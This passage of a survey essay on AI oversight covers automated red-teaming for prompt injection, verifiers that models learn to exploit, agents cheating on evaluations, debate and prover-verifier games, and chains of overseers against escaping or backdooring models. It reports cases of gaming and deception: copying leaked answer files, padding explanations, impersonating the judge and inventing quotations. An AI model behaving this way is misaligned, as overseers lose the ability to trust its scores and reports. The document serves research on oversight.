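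Programs do some of the validity checks and language models do the rest. A program can check an attack's length or format. Other conditions need more judgment, such as the rule that an image swapped into a document must keep the facts the user's task depends on. Wallace and colleagues say they inspected the checks and found them highly effective, but they give no error rate. If a language model accepts an invalid attack, that attack can earn a reward, so GPT-Red could still learn to exploit the language models' checks.

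In step 6, the scorers usually check separately whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender finished the user's task. A defender that ignored every web page would be hard to hijack, but it would fail the second check.

### Tasks that a program can score

An earlier OpenAI paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), explains why prompt injection is hard to score. An attacker might want the defender to do almost anything, from leaking a file to answering in the wrong language, and no single grader covers all these goals. GPT-Red's developers dealt with this by fixing each task's goal in advance. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), says every environment specifies what the attacker controls and what counts as success.

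Once the goal is fixed, a program can often check whether the attack succeeded. In some tasks, the developer tells the defender never to reveal a PIN, and a program can search the reply for it. In others, the defender has to turn text into a fixed format, and a program can check whether the format is intact. The attacker and defender often get opposite rewards, depending on which one succeeded. Some of these tasks also include conditions that a language model grades.

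A program that compares strings can't follow instructions in the text it searches, whereas a language model judging the exchange might follow the planted instructions just as the defender did. The program is also far cheaper than human labels.

A program is therefore a principled place to end the chain of checks when the question is whether a reply contains a certain PIN. Anyone can read the code and rerun it, and no argument in the reply can change the result. But people still have to decide whether this is the right question.

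### A rubric and two filters for harmful answers

GPT-Red also learned to write jailbreaks. No string search can recognise every harmful answer, so these tasks use a rubric that scores how close the defender's answer comes to a maximally harmful one. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it. Wallace and colleagues added two filters to stop the attacker from exploiting the rubric.

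The first rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. Without it, the attacker could supply the harmful material, and the defender's translation would score as a very harmful answer even though the user had learned nothing new. But someone or something has to judge which changes are superficial. That is easy for a translation but harder when the defender arranges scattered facts into a working procedure, because the arrangement may be the part the user lacked.

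The second filter rejects attacks that don't look like plausible conversations with a user. This should exclude strange text that happens to produce a high score. It also excludes some attacks that real people use, since a determined attacker doesn't care whether a message looks natural. Deciding which conversations are plausible is again a matter of judgment.

Neither filter deals with convincing but useless answers, which fooled every output-based judge that Panfilov and colleagues tested. GPT-Red has so far been trained less on jailbreaks than on prompt injections, and the main results are about prompt injections.

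### How far to trust the results

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on several kinds of attack that it had kept out of the model's training.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 public competition | Attack success rate below 4% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and datasets and a type of task left out of training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| Attacks that people wrote for the same competition | Resisted 100%, after a correction |

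The second row is lower partly because the test was deliberately hard. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. The figure of under 4% may overstate the danger in real products, which have other safeguards. It may also understate the danger, because GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks by the same attacker. As with Adv-RM, one attacker's failure is limited evidence that others would fail.

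Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that all of their evaluations contain wrong labels, ambiguous cases or errors in the reward, which sometimes make a score of 100% impossible. They don't estimate how common these are. Such errors matter more as the defender improves. Suppose a scorer wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes. About 1% of the reported successes are false if half of all attacks really work, but about a quarter are false if only 3% work.

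In the test of attacks written by people, for example, the scorer reported only one success against GPT-5.6, and human inspection found that it had misgraded that attempt. Wallace and colleagues don't mention a similar inspection of the attempts that the scorer counted as failures.

Direct prompt injections arrive in the user's message rather than in a web page or file. OpenAI reports that 0.05% of those written by GPT-Red worked against GPT-5.6 Sol. False positives in that test therefore can't exceed 0.05% of the attacks, but the result doesn't limit false negatives, because a program that missed most of the leaks would also produce a low rate.

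### When the specification is wrong

A program ends the regress only for the property it checks, and that property may differ from the one people care about. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers often exploited such differences. In one task, the developer's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading code would report as a violation. Whoever wrote the rule probably didn't mean to ban Chinese, but a defender trained on this result would learn to avoid replying in it.

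A program can also miss a successful attack. In another task, GPT-Red worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities. Fourteen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN, and none of them needs to contain it. A program that only searched each reply for the PIN would miss the leak.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the general asymmetry. Failing a check for something that every correct output must have is evidence that an output is wrong, but passing shows only that the check found none of the failures it covers.

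Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured how an incomplete check can affect training. They had a small model explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request by citing the features that mattered, such as the user's role. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out exactly which features determined each decision. Training the model on a score based on this exact check raised the quality of its explanations from 0.731 to 0.871.

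The researchers then trained on a simpler check, which tested only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. By the end, the model scored 0.940 on that check, but its exact score had dropped to 0.667. It had learned to pad its explanations, one of which cited eight features when only three mattered. The simpler check tested sufficiency correctly but could not penalise irrelevant features.

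A program can also go out of date. When Arunkumar and colleagues removed the most influential rule from the checker's copy of one policy, the checker got about 10% of all decisions wrong, and nobody would have known without the correct policy for comparison.

Even a proof checker can accept a correct proof about the wrong problem, because it only checks that a program meets its written specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write code in Dafny, a language with such a checker. The model could earn the same reward by solving the intended problem or by changing the problem in a way that passed the anti-cheating checks.

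Developers can look for these gaps before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, or running large numbers of unusual inputs through a checker to see what it wrongly accepts. In its experiments, realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, structured data and code led to high rewards for incorrect outputs. Fuzzing needs a separate check to decide which accepted inputs are wrong, so it adds another level to the chain, but only for the cases it finds.

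### When the attacker can alter or search the environment

A correct program can still give a misleading verdict if the model being tested can change what the program reads or find the expected answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from automated contract review in which some agents could read files left over from earlier tests, including the expected answers, and copied those answers word for word. In one test, they passed all 47 cases. When Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools, the pass rate was 68.1%. In five other tests, the agents with access also scored 100%, while pass rates without the files and tools ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

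Wahi noticed the cheating because one of the 47 cases was broken. Its expected answer treated an ordinary full stop as a serious legal violation, which no honest analysis would do, so a perfect score was suspicious. He now plants impossible cases. This can reveal kinds of cheating that nobody has thought of, but an agent that recognised a planted case could deliberately fail it.

Cybersecurity tests have a similar weakness. An agent must usually break into a practice system and retrieve a secret string, which a program then checks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. In the other passes, they cheated, for example by looking up a published solution. The program checked only whether the string was correct, not how the model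 had obtained it. Strict warnings reduced the cheating but didn't eliminate it.

Cheating can greatly change the result of an evaluation. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR, an evaluation organisation, estimated that the model can handle tasks of either 11 or 270 hours, depending on how cheating is counted. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Even if that is true, it wouldn't make the checkers any harder to fool for a model trained to attack them.

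*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* shows how common exploitable checkers are. Three models tried to cheat on 1,860 computer tasks without seeing the checking code, and succeeded on 409 (22%). They sometimes supplied fake versions of the software the checker tested for.

The researchers then moved the checkers for 102 tasks into a separate workspace, out of the agents' reach, and had a weaker model attack and repair them for up to 15 rounds. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 managed to cheat.

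| | Can't read the checking code | Can read the checking code |
|---|---|---|
| Original checkers | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate workspace | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After repairs | 12.1% | 63.1% |

So most of the protection disappears if the attacker gets the code. Stricter checkers can also reject honest work. Without the steps that tested each repair against legitimate solutions, Opus 5's rate of solving the tasks properly was 71.2%, compared with 91.2% for the full method.

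These figures also raise the regress again, because a language model decided which passes were real exploits, as in the earlier work on hardening verifiers. In the audit of 1,860 tasks, people reviewed the first 49 tasks with a reported exploit and found no false positives. If those 49 were typical, the overall share of false reports would probably be below about 6%. The review gives little information about cheating that the language model mistook for honest work.

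### Where no program can define the harm

Programs can check whether an agent sent a file to a certain address, but they generally can't check whether advice is dangerous or a contract review is sound. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites evidence of a "reliability cliff", a sharp drop in agreement with the truth as soon as a reward can no longer be checked mechanically.

Wahi's experience with judges fits this. He ran systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of another, the agent, and kept the versions that scored best. In one, a judge compared the agent's reasons with a reference explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after the instructions began to require a preamble full of terms the judge rewarded, but the agent got no better at finding problems in contracts.

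He also tuned a judge of code quality on 15 software directories until it matched the reference score 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, the rate was only 51.9%, which implies that the judge matched fewer than half of the scores outside the tuning set. Overfitting is a likely reason, but the labels also differed. Senior engineers had scored only the 15 tuning directories, and a model calibrated to their scores had labelled the other 39, so the drop doesn't cleanly measure how much agreement with people the judge lost.

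Wahi concludes that a language model can advise on a change but shouldn't have final authority over it. In his system, a change to the instructions must first pass mechanical checks, such as a limit on the number of edits and a search for phrases that tell the agent to read files. A language model called the Teacher reviews the change next, but it can't overrule a mechanical rejection. The system then applies the change, reruns the tests, and reverses the change if the pass rate falls.

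Over about 50 rounds, the system blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed both the mechanical checks and the Teacher before lowering the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Rerunning the tests was therefore the most useful safeguard, and a program can compare two pass rates perfectly. But in two of the contract tests, a language model judge decides which cases pass, so for those tests the program only counts the judge's verdicts.

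## Prover-verifier games and debate: making a weak judge sufficient

When no program can define a harm, a person or a model has to judge it, and that judge may be weaker than the model that wrote the output. Complexity theory, which studies how much work it takes to solve a problem, offers some hope. A checker with very little time can reliably assess a much stronger party if the rules of their exchange force that party to expose its mistakes.

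Suppose Alice claims that the numbers 7, 3, 9, 4, 6, 2, 8 and 5 add up to 45, when they add up to 44. The judge can look up one number and do one small addition at a time, but can't add up the whole list. Bob can, and he wants to expose the mistake.

1. Alice has to say what each half adds up to, and her two figures must add up to 45. She says 23 and 22.
2. The second half really adds up to 21, so Bob challenges it. Alice splits it into 8 and 14.
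3. Bob challenges the 14. Alice says the last two numbers are 8 and 6.
4. Bob points to the 6. The judge looks at the list, sees a 5 and rejects Alice's claim.

If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her halves must be wrong too, so she can choose where to put the mistake but can't remove it. A list of about a million numbers takes 20 splits, so the judge checks 20 additions and one number.

The protocol is complete, meaning an honest Alice can get a true claim accepted whatever Bob does. It is also sound, meaning Alice can't get a false claim accepted if Bob plays well. The chain of checks ends with a judge that must decide a small final question correctly but doesn't have to resist every attack.

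### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to language models, replacing the back-and-forth with a single written solution. The prover, a large model from the GPT-4 family, solved school mathematics problems, and the verifier, a much smaller model, scored how convincing each solution was.

When the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, it became accurate but hard to follow. It solved each question in several ways, and later its text became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged its work less accurately and more slowly than the original model's.

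The alternative runs in rounds, each with two phases:

1. A fresh verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. A fresh prover trains against this verifier. Its instructions tell it to be helpful half the time and sneaky the other half. The helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky one should write incorrect solutions that convince it.

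For each problem, the prover writes several solutions. Let $V'$ be a solution's score minus the average score for that problem. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it doesn't} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A sneaky prover therefore gets a reward of 0.8 for a wrong solution that scores 0.8 above average, and −0.8 for a correct one with the same score. A reward that put fitting the role ahead of being convincing worked worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that under this reward the two roles drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without finding mistakes.

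The verifier became harder to fool. The researchers attacked it with sneaky provers trained separately on three kinds of reward. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, after the initial round none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps. With a thousandth, two of the three still worked until round 4. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

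People also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they found these as easy to judge as the original model's, even though the prover had become much more accurate. It was still less accurate than the prover trained only for right answers, a loss that the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by having a second model rewrite finished solutions so they are easier to check, but the paper doesn't yet include tests with people.

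Meanwhile, people got worse at spotting mistakes in the sneaky prover's solutions. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot study behind this result potentially flawed, but if the result is correct, the training that hardens the verifier also produces a model that is better at fooling people.

Both phases need known answers, because the verifier is trained to recognize correct solutions and the sneaky prover's reward depends on its solution being wrong. The chain of checks therefore ends with an answer key, and using the verifier on problems without one means extrapolating. Kirchner and colleagues also prove that a complete and sound verifier corresponds to an equilibrium of the game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first. Like AdvGame's proof, theirs assumes models more flexible than real neural networks, and training may never reach the equilibrium. *Neural Interactive Proofs*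 reports further theoretical limitations of the protocol behind this game.

### Debate, and flaws that nobody can find

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise models on questions that people can't judge directly. Two models argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge, and each earns a reward for winning. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute.

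*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. A second model claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first model traces through the function, and the dispute narrows until it depends on which version of a library the company runs. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

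In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with a modest amount of time can use debate to decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with modest memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how much of the debate the judge has to read and concludes that even complex tasks need very few human judgments.

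The limited computing power of real debaters matters a lot. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests with people as debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but he can't tell which, so he has to guess. If he guesses wrong, the debate ends on a true claim and Alice wins.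 In the adding game, Bob could find the mistake by adding up each half himself.

In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater with realistic computing power can beat a dishonest one with exponentially more. The method requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, instead of expanding only the disputed part. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this text can be far too long to produce, even when the model's own computation is short. Breaking the computation into smaller questions avoids the long text but makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

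### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper, Bob gives each of Alice's claims a probability and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice has to show that a probability he gave is too high or too low.

In the example with primes, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true while saying they can't all be true. Alice picks a claim and says Bob's probability is too low. If the claim turns out to be true, she earns 0.1, and if it is false, she loses 0.9. Alice can't locate the false claim either, so she wins nine times in ten and earns nothing on average. She can profit only if she knows something that Bob's probabilities leave out.

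The full protocol repeats this over several levels, and a person judges only the last question. The main theorem covers a debate with $d$ levels and $q$ claims at each level, and it has two parts.

The completeness guarantee is that an honest Alice earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, whatever Bob does, under two assumptions. Alice must be able to answer every smaller question that her argument could lead to. Her argument must also be stable, which means that if each claim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$.

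Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to erase the majority, so $\rho = 4$. A proof whose ten steps must all be right has $\rho = 10$, because a 10% chance of error at each step could make it certain that one is wrong. The larger $\rho$ is, the less an honest Alice is guaranteed to earn.

For soundness, Bob can hold Alice's average payoff to at most

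$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is a small error that Bob can reduce by using more computing power. This part needs neither assumption. If Alice's argument is unstable, the protocol may reject it even when it is true, but an unstable argument doesn't help her defend a false answer.

The guarantee can require a lot of computation from Bob. If $\rho = 4$, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/256 with three levels and about 1 in 4 million with ten. The error $\eta$ has to be smaller than this, and the theorem's upper limit on Bob's computation grows with $1/\eta^2$, which is at least 65,000 for three levels and 18 trillion for ten. The limit also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion for ten claims per level. A real Bob might need far less computation than this limit.

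A July 2026 version corrects the definition of stability in the main theorem. It still defines the right answer to a final question as whatever the human judge says it is. As with AdvGame's equilibrium, the guarantee doesn't cover a judge who is wrong.

### Experiments with weak judges

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. The test is demanding but sensible, because training pushes debaters towards whatever persuades the judge.

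Most experiments have measured average accuracy instead, with mixed results. Debate helped in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found smaller and less consistent benefits when judges had the same information as the debaters.

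In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. A critic commented on a stronger model's answer, and a weaker judge then assessed it. In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them, though five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Further rounds of argument added nothing, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique.

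None of those models were trained to win. Kenton and colleagues tested debate while training models on mathematics problems, and found that a trained critic kept a weak judge accurate for longer. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with a critic and 77.3% with an answer key. With the judge alone, the policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost every answer contained such comments. The comments didn't appear when a critic was trained alongside the policy. In early tests, critics that weren't trained did no better than no critic.

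But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this, though they left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the policy of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the policy reply made the judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

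In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared people with language models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known topics in science and technology, with one assigned to argue for the false answer. The table shows how often judges chose the true answer.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
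| People, after hearing only one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, voting by confidence after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Claude's drop could be due to chance. The improvement for individual people is probably real, but they started below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers recruited many people with false beliefs about the topics. After the debate, they were still wrong 42% of the time. Judges who reported high confidence did better. In a larger sample, the most confident 28% were right 75% of the time. Debate can therefore help a person who has to decide, but the resulting judgments are much less reliable than the theorems assume.

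### When the judge is biased or the question is about harm

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can sway the judge. They had 369 people read debates about detective stories and choose the culprit. In most debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to frame the rest. The researchers applied these tricks equally to true and false accusations, and found that they shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

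The experiment included only debates in which a trick changed the verdict of at least one of six language models, so an average trick might have less effect. But a debater trained against human judges might find more effective tricks. People chose correctly 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is weaker evidence of bias, because the truthful side spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, and the two in which it spoke first may have been easier.

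Even rare errors can decide a debate if the debaters control where it ends. If the judge always misreads the same thousand numbers in the earlier list of a million, it is still right about a random number 99.9% of the time. But a dishonest Alice can put her mistake where the judge will misread the number in her favour, and a dishonest Bob can steer an honest Alice to a number that the judge will get wrong. The judge must therefore be right about every final question that a debater can reach, though it doesn't have to resist every argument. Carro and colleagues cite a similar argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, who suggest that a varied jury might reduce the danger. As with ensembles, that would depend on the jurors making different mistakes.

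When the question is about harm, the last step may still be a large one. Suppose a critic says that an answer about a toxic chemical would help a poisoner, and a defender replies that the same details are in a public safety manual. The judge can check the manual, but someone still has to decide whether the answer is harmless because the details are already public, and that decision is as open to bias as the original question.

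*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses debate for this kind of judgment. Two small models, a critic and a defender, argue about a response to a possible jailbreak before a third small model, the judge. The system first picks the five safety aspects most relevant to the case, partly because small models tend to drift off topic in long exchanges. This keeps the debate focused, but the aspects still aren't questions of fact, and a model may pick the wrong five.

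Researchers have also tried to base safety cases on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. According to Elasky and colleagues, the argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) depends on debate supplying a reward that developers can trust, and on assumptions about whether training converges, whether the models explore enough and whether obfuscated arguments can be handled. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that AI developers often use safety cases to justify a system they have already built, whereas older safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This matters for debate because Kenton and colleagues learned which word limits they needed by watching early training runs go wrong.

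Ending the chain with a small final question is principled when anyone can settle it by looking, as with a number in a list or the version of a library. When the question is about harm, ending there is a practical choice that depends on how well the judge resists debaters trained to persuade it. Kenton and colleagues measured that resistance on questions with known answers, and they expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive ones when there is no known answer.

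## Chains of overseers: whether more levels help

Debate relies on one weak judge to supervise much stronger models. Another plan is to work in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one, and so on. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) call this nested scalable oversight in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They estimate how often such a chain would succeed, and find that extra levels help only in games that already favour the overseer.

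### One step: a guard against a stronger model

Engels and colleagues treat each step as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. They rate both sides with the Elo system from chess. If the ratings are $E_G$ and $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal, and a 1 in 11 chance when its rating is 400 points lower. Each model also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The researchers plotted skill at each game against this general rating and fitted lines.

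| Game | The Guard's task | What happens as models improve | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group by discussion and voting | Guards gain faster than Houdinis | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the true side of an argument | Judges gain, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Houdinis gain faster than Guards | 10.0% |
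| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Guards gain, Houdinis don't | 9.4% |

The last column gives the chance that the whole chain succeeds with the best number of steps, when the target's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's. Debate's estimate is by far the highest but barely above chance, because a judge that picks sides at random wins 50% of debates. A random player almost never wins the other games.

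These estimates also go beyond the data. The general ratings of the tested models ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points stronger. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because they produced working faults more often. Those faults were no more likely to get past the Guard, so the trend reflects programming skill more than deception. In Wargames, a language model decides whether the AI escaped, so the success rate depends on one more scorer.

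### Choosing the number of steps

A chain succeeds only if the Guard wins at every step, so Engels and colleagues multiply the probabilities. In the simplest case, a point of general rating is worth one point in the game for both sides. Let $D$ be the general gap between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and $A$ the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. With $n$ equal steps, each Houdini leads its Guard by $D/n - A$ points in the game, and the chain succeeds with probability

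$$p_{\text{win}}(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D/n - A)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

Each added step makes the individual games easier but gives the Guard one more game to win. The next table applies the formula to an invented gap of 800 points.

| Steps | Guard has a 400-point advantage | Neither side has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 23.0% | 0.01% |

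In the first column, four steps are best and nearly quadruple the chance of success. In the second, adding steps only lowers the chance, because the Guard has to win every game and has at most an even chance of winning each one, however small the steps become.

Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best when neither side has an advantage, and also when the Houdini's advantage is extremely large. Their numerical results suggest that the same holds in between. When the game strongly favours the Guard, the best number of steps approaches $D\ln(10)/400$, where $D$ is the gap, or about one step for every 174 points. The best number is never much higher than that.

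The formula assumes that the steps are independent, but the experiments covered only single steps. It also assumes that when a Guard wins, the stronger model can be trusted as the Guard in the next game. Catching a model's hidden fault doesn't by itself make the model honest, so a real chain would also need a way to correct the faults it finds.

Developers might also have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. Engels and colleagues propose measuring the accumulated risk as a half-life, the time until the chance of having kept control falls to 50%. A chain that succeeds 95% of the time would reach that point after about 14 uses.

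### Critiques of critiques

Extra levels might also help if each one makes the judging easier. Checking a long proof is hard, but checking someone's claim that line 12 is wrong may be manageable. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether a critique of a critique is easier still to judge.

They recruited 32 graduates to answer multiple-choice questions, 64 for each subject. A first-level critic read two people's answers and gave a verdict. A second-level critic also read two first-level critiques, and a third-level critic also read two second-level critiques. The table shows how often each was correct on the two tests that went to the third level.

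| | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Person answering alone | 49.1% | 66.3% |
| First-level critic | 58.1% | 82.5% |
| Second-level critic | 60.9% | 90.6% |
| Third-level critic | 67.2% | 93.8% |
| Majority vote of seven people answering alone | 57.0% | 85.9% |

A third-level verdict takes seven people's work, so the last row is the fairer comparison. In mathematics, a vote among seven people produced most of the improvement. Votes among lower-level critics, at about the same total effort, did better, reaching 63.3% in English and 91.2% in mathematics. The third level beat those votes by only two or three questions out of 64. On three other tests, which stopped at the second level, critics beat the best equal-effort vote by about one question at most.

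The researchers then gave people AI models' work on questions that most of the people found too hard. Some people first answered the questions alone. Others then judged a model's answers, its critiques of those answers, or its critiques of those critiques.

| Test and model | Alone | With AI answers | With AI critiques | With AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
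| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Most of the gain came from seeing the AI's answers. The last level lowered accuracy in three of the four cases, though only by one to three questions, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues found these results encouraging because people usually did better than the AI work they were judging. That is a fair reason to use critiques, but a weak reason to add a third level. The critics also weren't trying to mislead anyone, whereas a policy trained against them might.

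Models gained even less when they judged other outputs of the same model. On difficult mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 31.7% for its first answers to 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9% over three levels of critique. The gains were small because the model mostly repeated whatever the level below had agreed on. Its critique was right 98.4% of the time when both answers it read were right, 55.5% when they disagreed, and 1.1% when both were wrong. Higher levels behaved in much the same way. A critic that goes along with its input adds nothing at any level, though newer models may be better critics.

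Developers can train the extra level instead of just prompting for it. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model based on Llama 3 8B answered requests, judged its own answers, and then acted as a meta-judge that compared its judgments. The researchers trained it on the judgments that the meta-judge preferred, and its verdicts came to agree better with people and with GPT-4. A third level can therefore improve the second even when one model fills every role. But the answers tended to grow longer during training, and the researchers had to add a rule to control their length.

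### When the top of the chain stops mattering

Whether a long chain is any use depends on what happens when one of its checks fails. In the chain formula from Atkinson and Peijnenburg, let $a$ now be the chance that a scorer is sound (right about a case) if its checker is sound, and $b$ the chance if its checker isn't. Counting levels up from the bottom,

$$P(n) = b + (a-b)\,P(n+1)$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, the table gives the chance that the bottom scorer is sound when $a = 0.95$.

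| Levels above the bottom scorer | $b = 0.5$, top sound 20% of the time | $b = 0.5$, top always sound | $b = 0$, top always sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

With $b = 0.5$, the chain settles near 0.91 whether the top level is poor or perfect, because each step multiplies the top's influence by $a - b = 0.45$. After five steps, the difference between the two tops is 1.5 percentage points. A developer can raise the settled value only by improving the links, not by adding levels. Raising $a$ from 0.95 to 0.99 would lift it to 0.98.

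When $b = 0$, a scorer can be sound only if everything above it is, so the probability that the last scorer is sound falls towards zero as levels are added. Nested oversight works this way because the whole chain fails if any overseer loses its game. A few levels can still help because smaller steps between them raise the chance of winning each game, which is like raising $a$.

Philosophers argued about the same difference for more than twenty years. Clarence Irving Lewis held that a probable belief must ultimately rest on something certain. Otherwise, he reasoned, multiplying endless fractions together would give zero. Hans Reichenbach objected that Lewis had left out $b$, the chance that a belief is true even though the reason given for it is false. Bertrand Russell had made the same mistake in 1948 and admitted it when Reichenbach wrote to him. Lewis still doubted that an endless chain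 could give anything but zero, and asked for a proof. Reichenbach died in 1953 without supplying one, and Atkinson and Peijnenburg later answered the challenge with the formula above.

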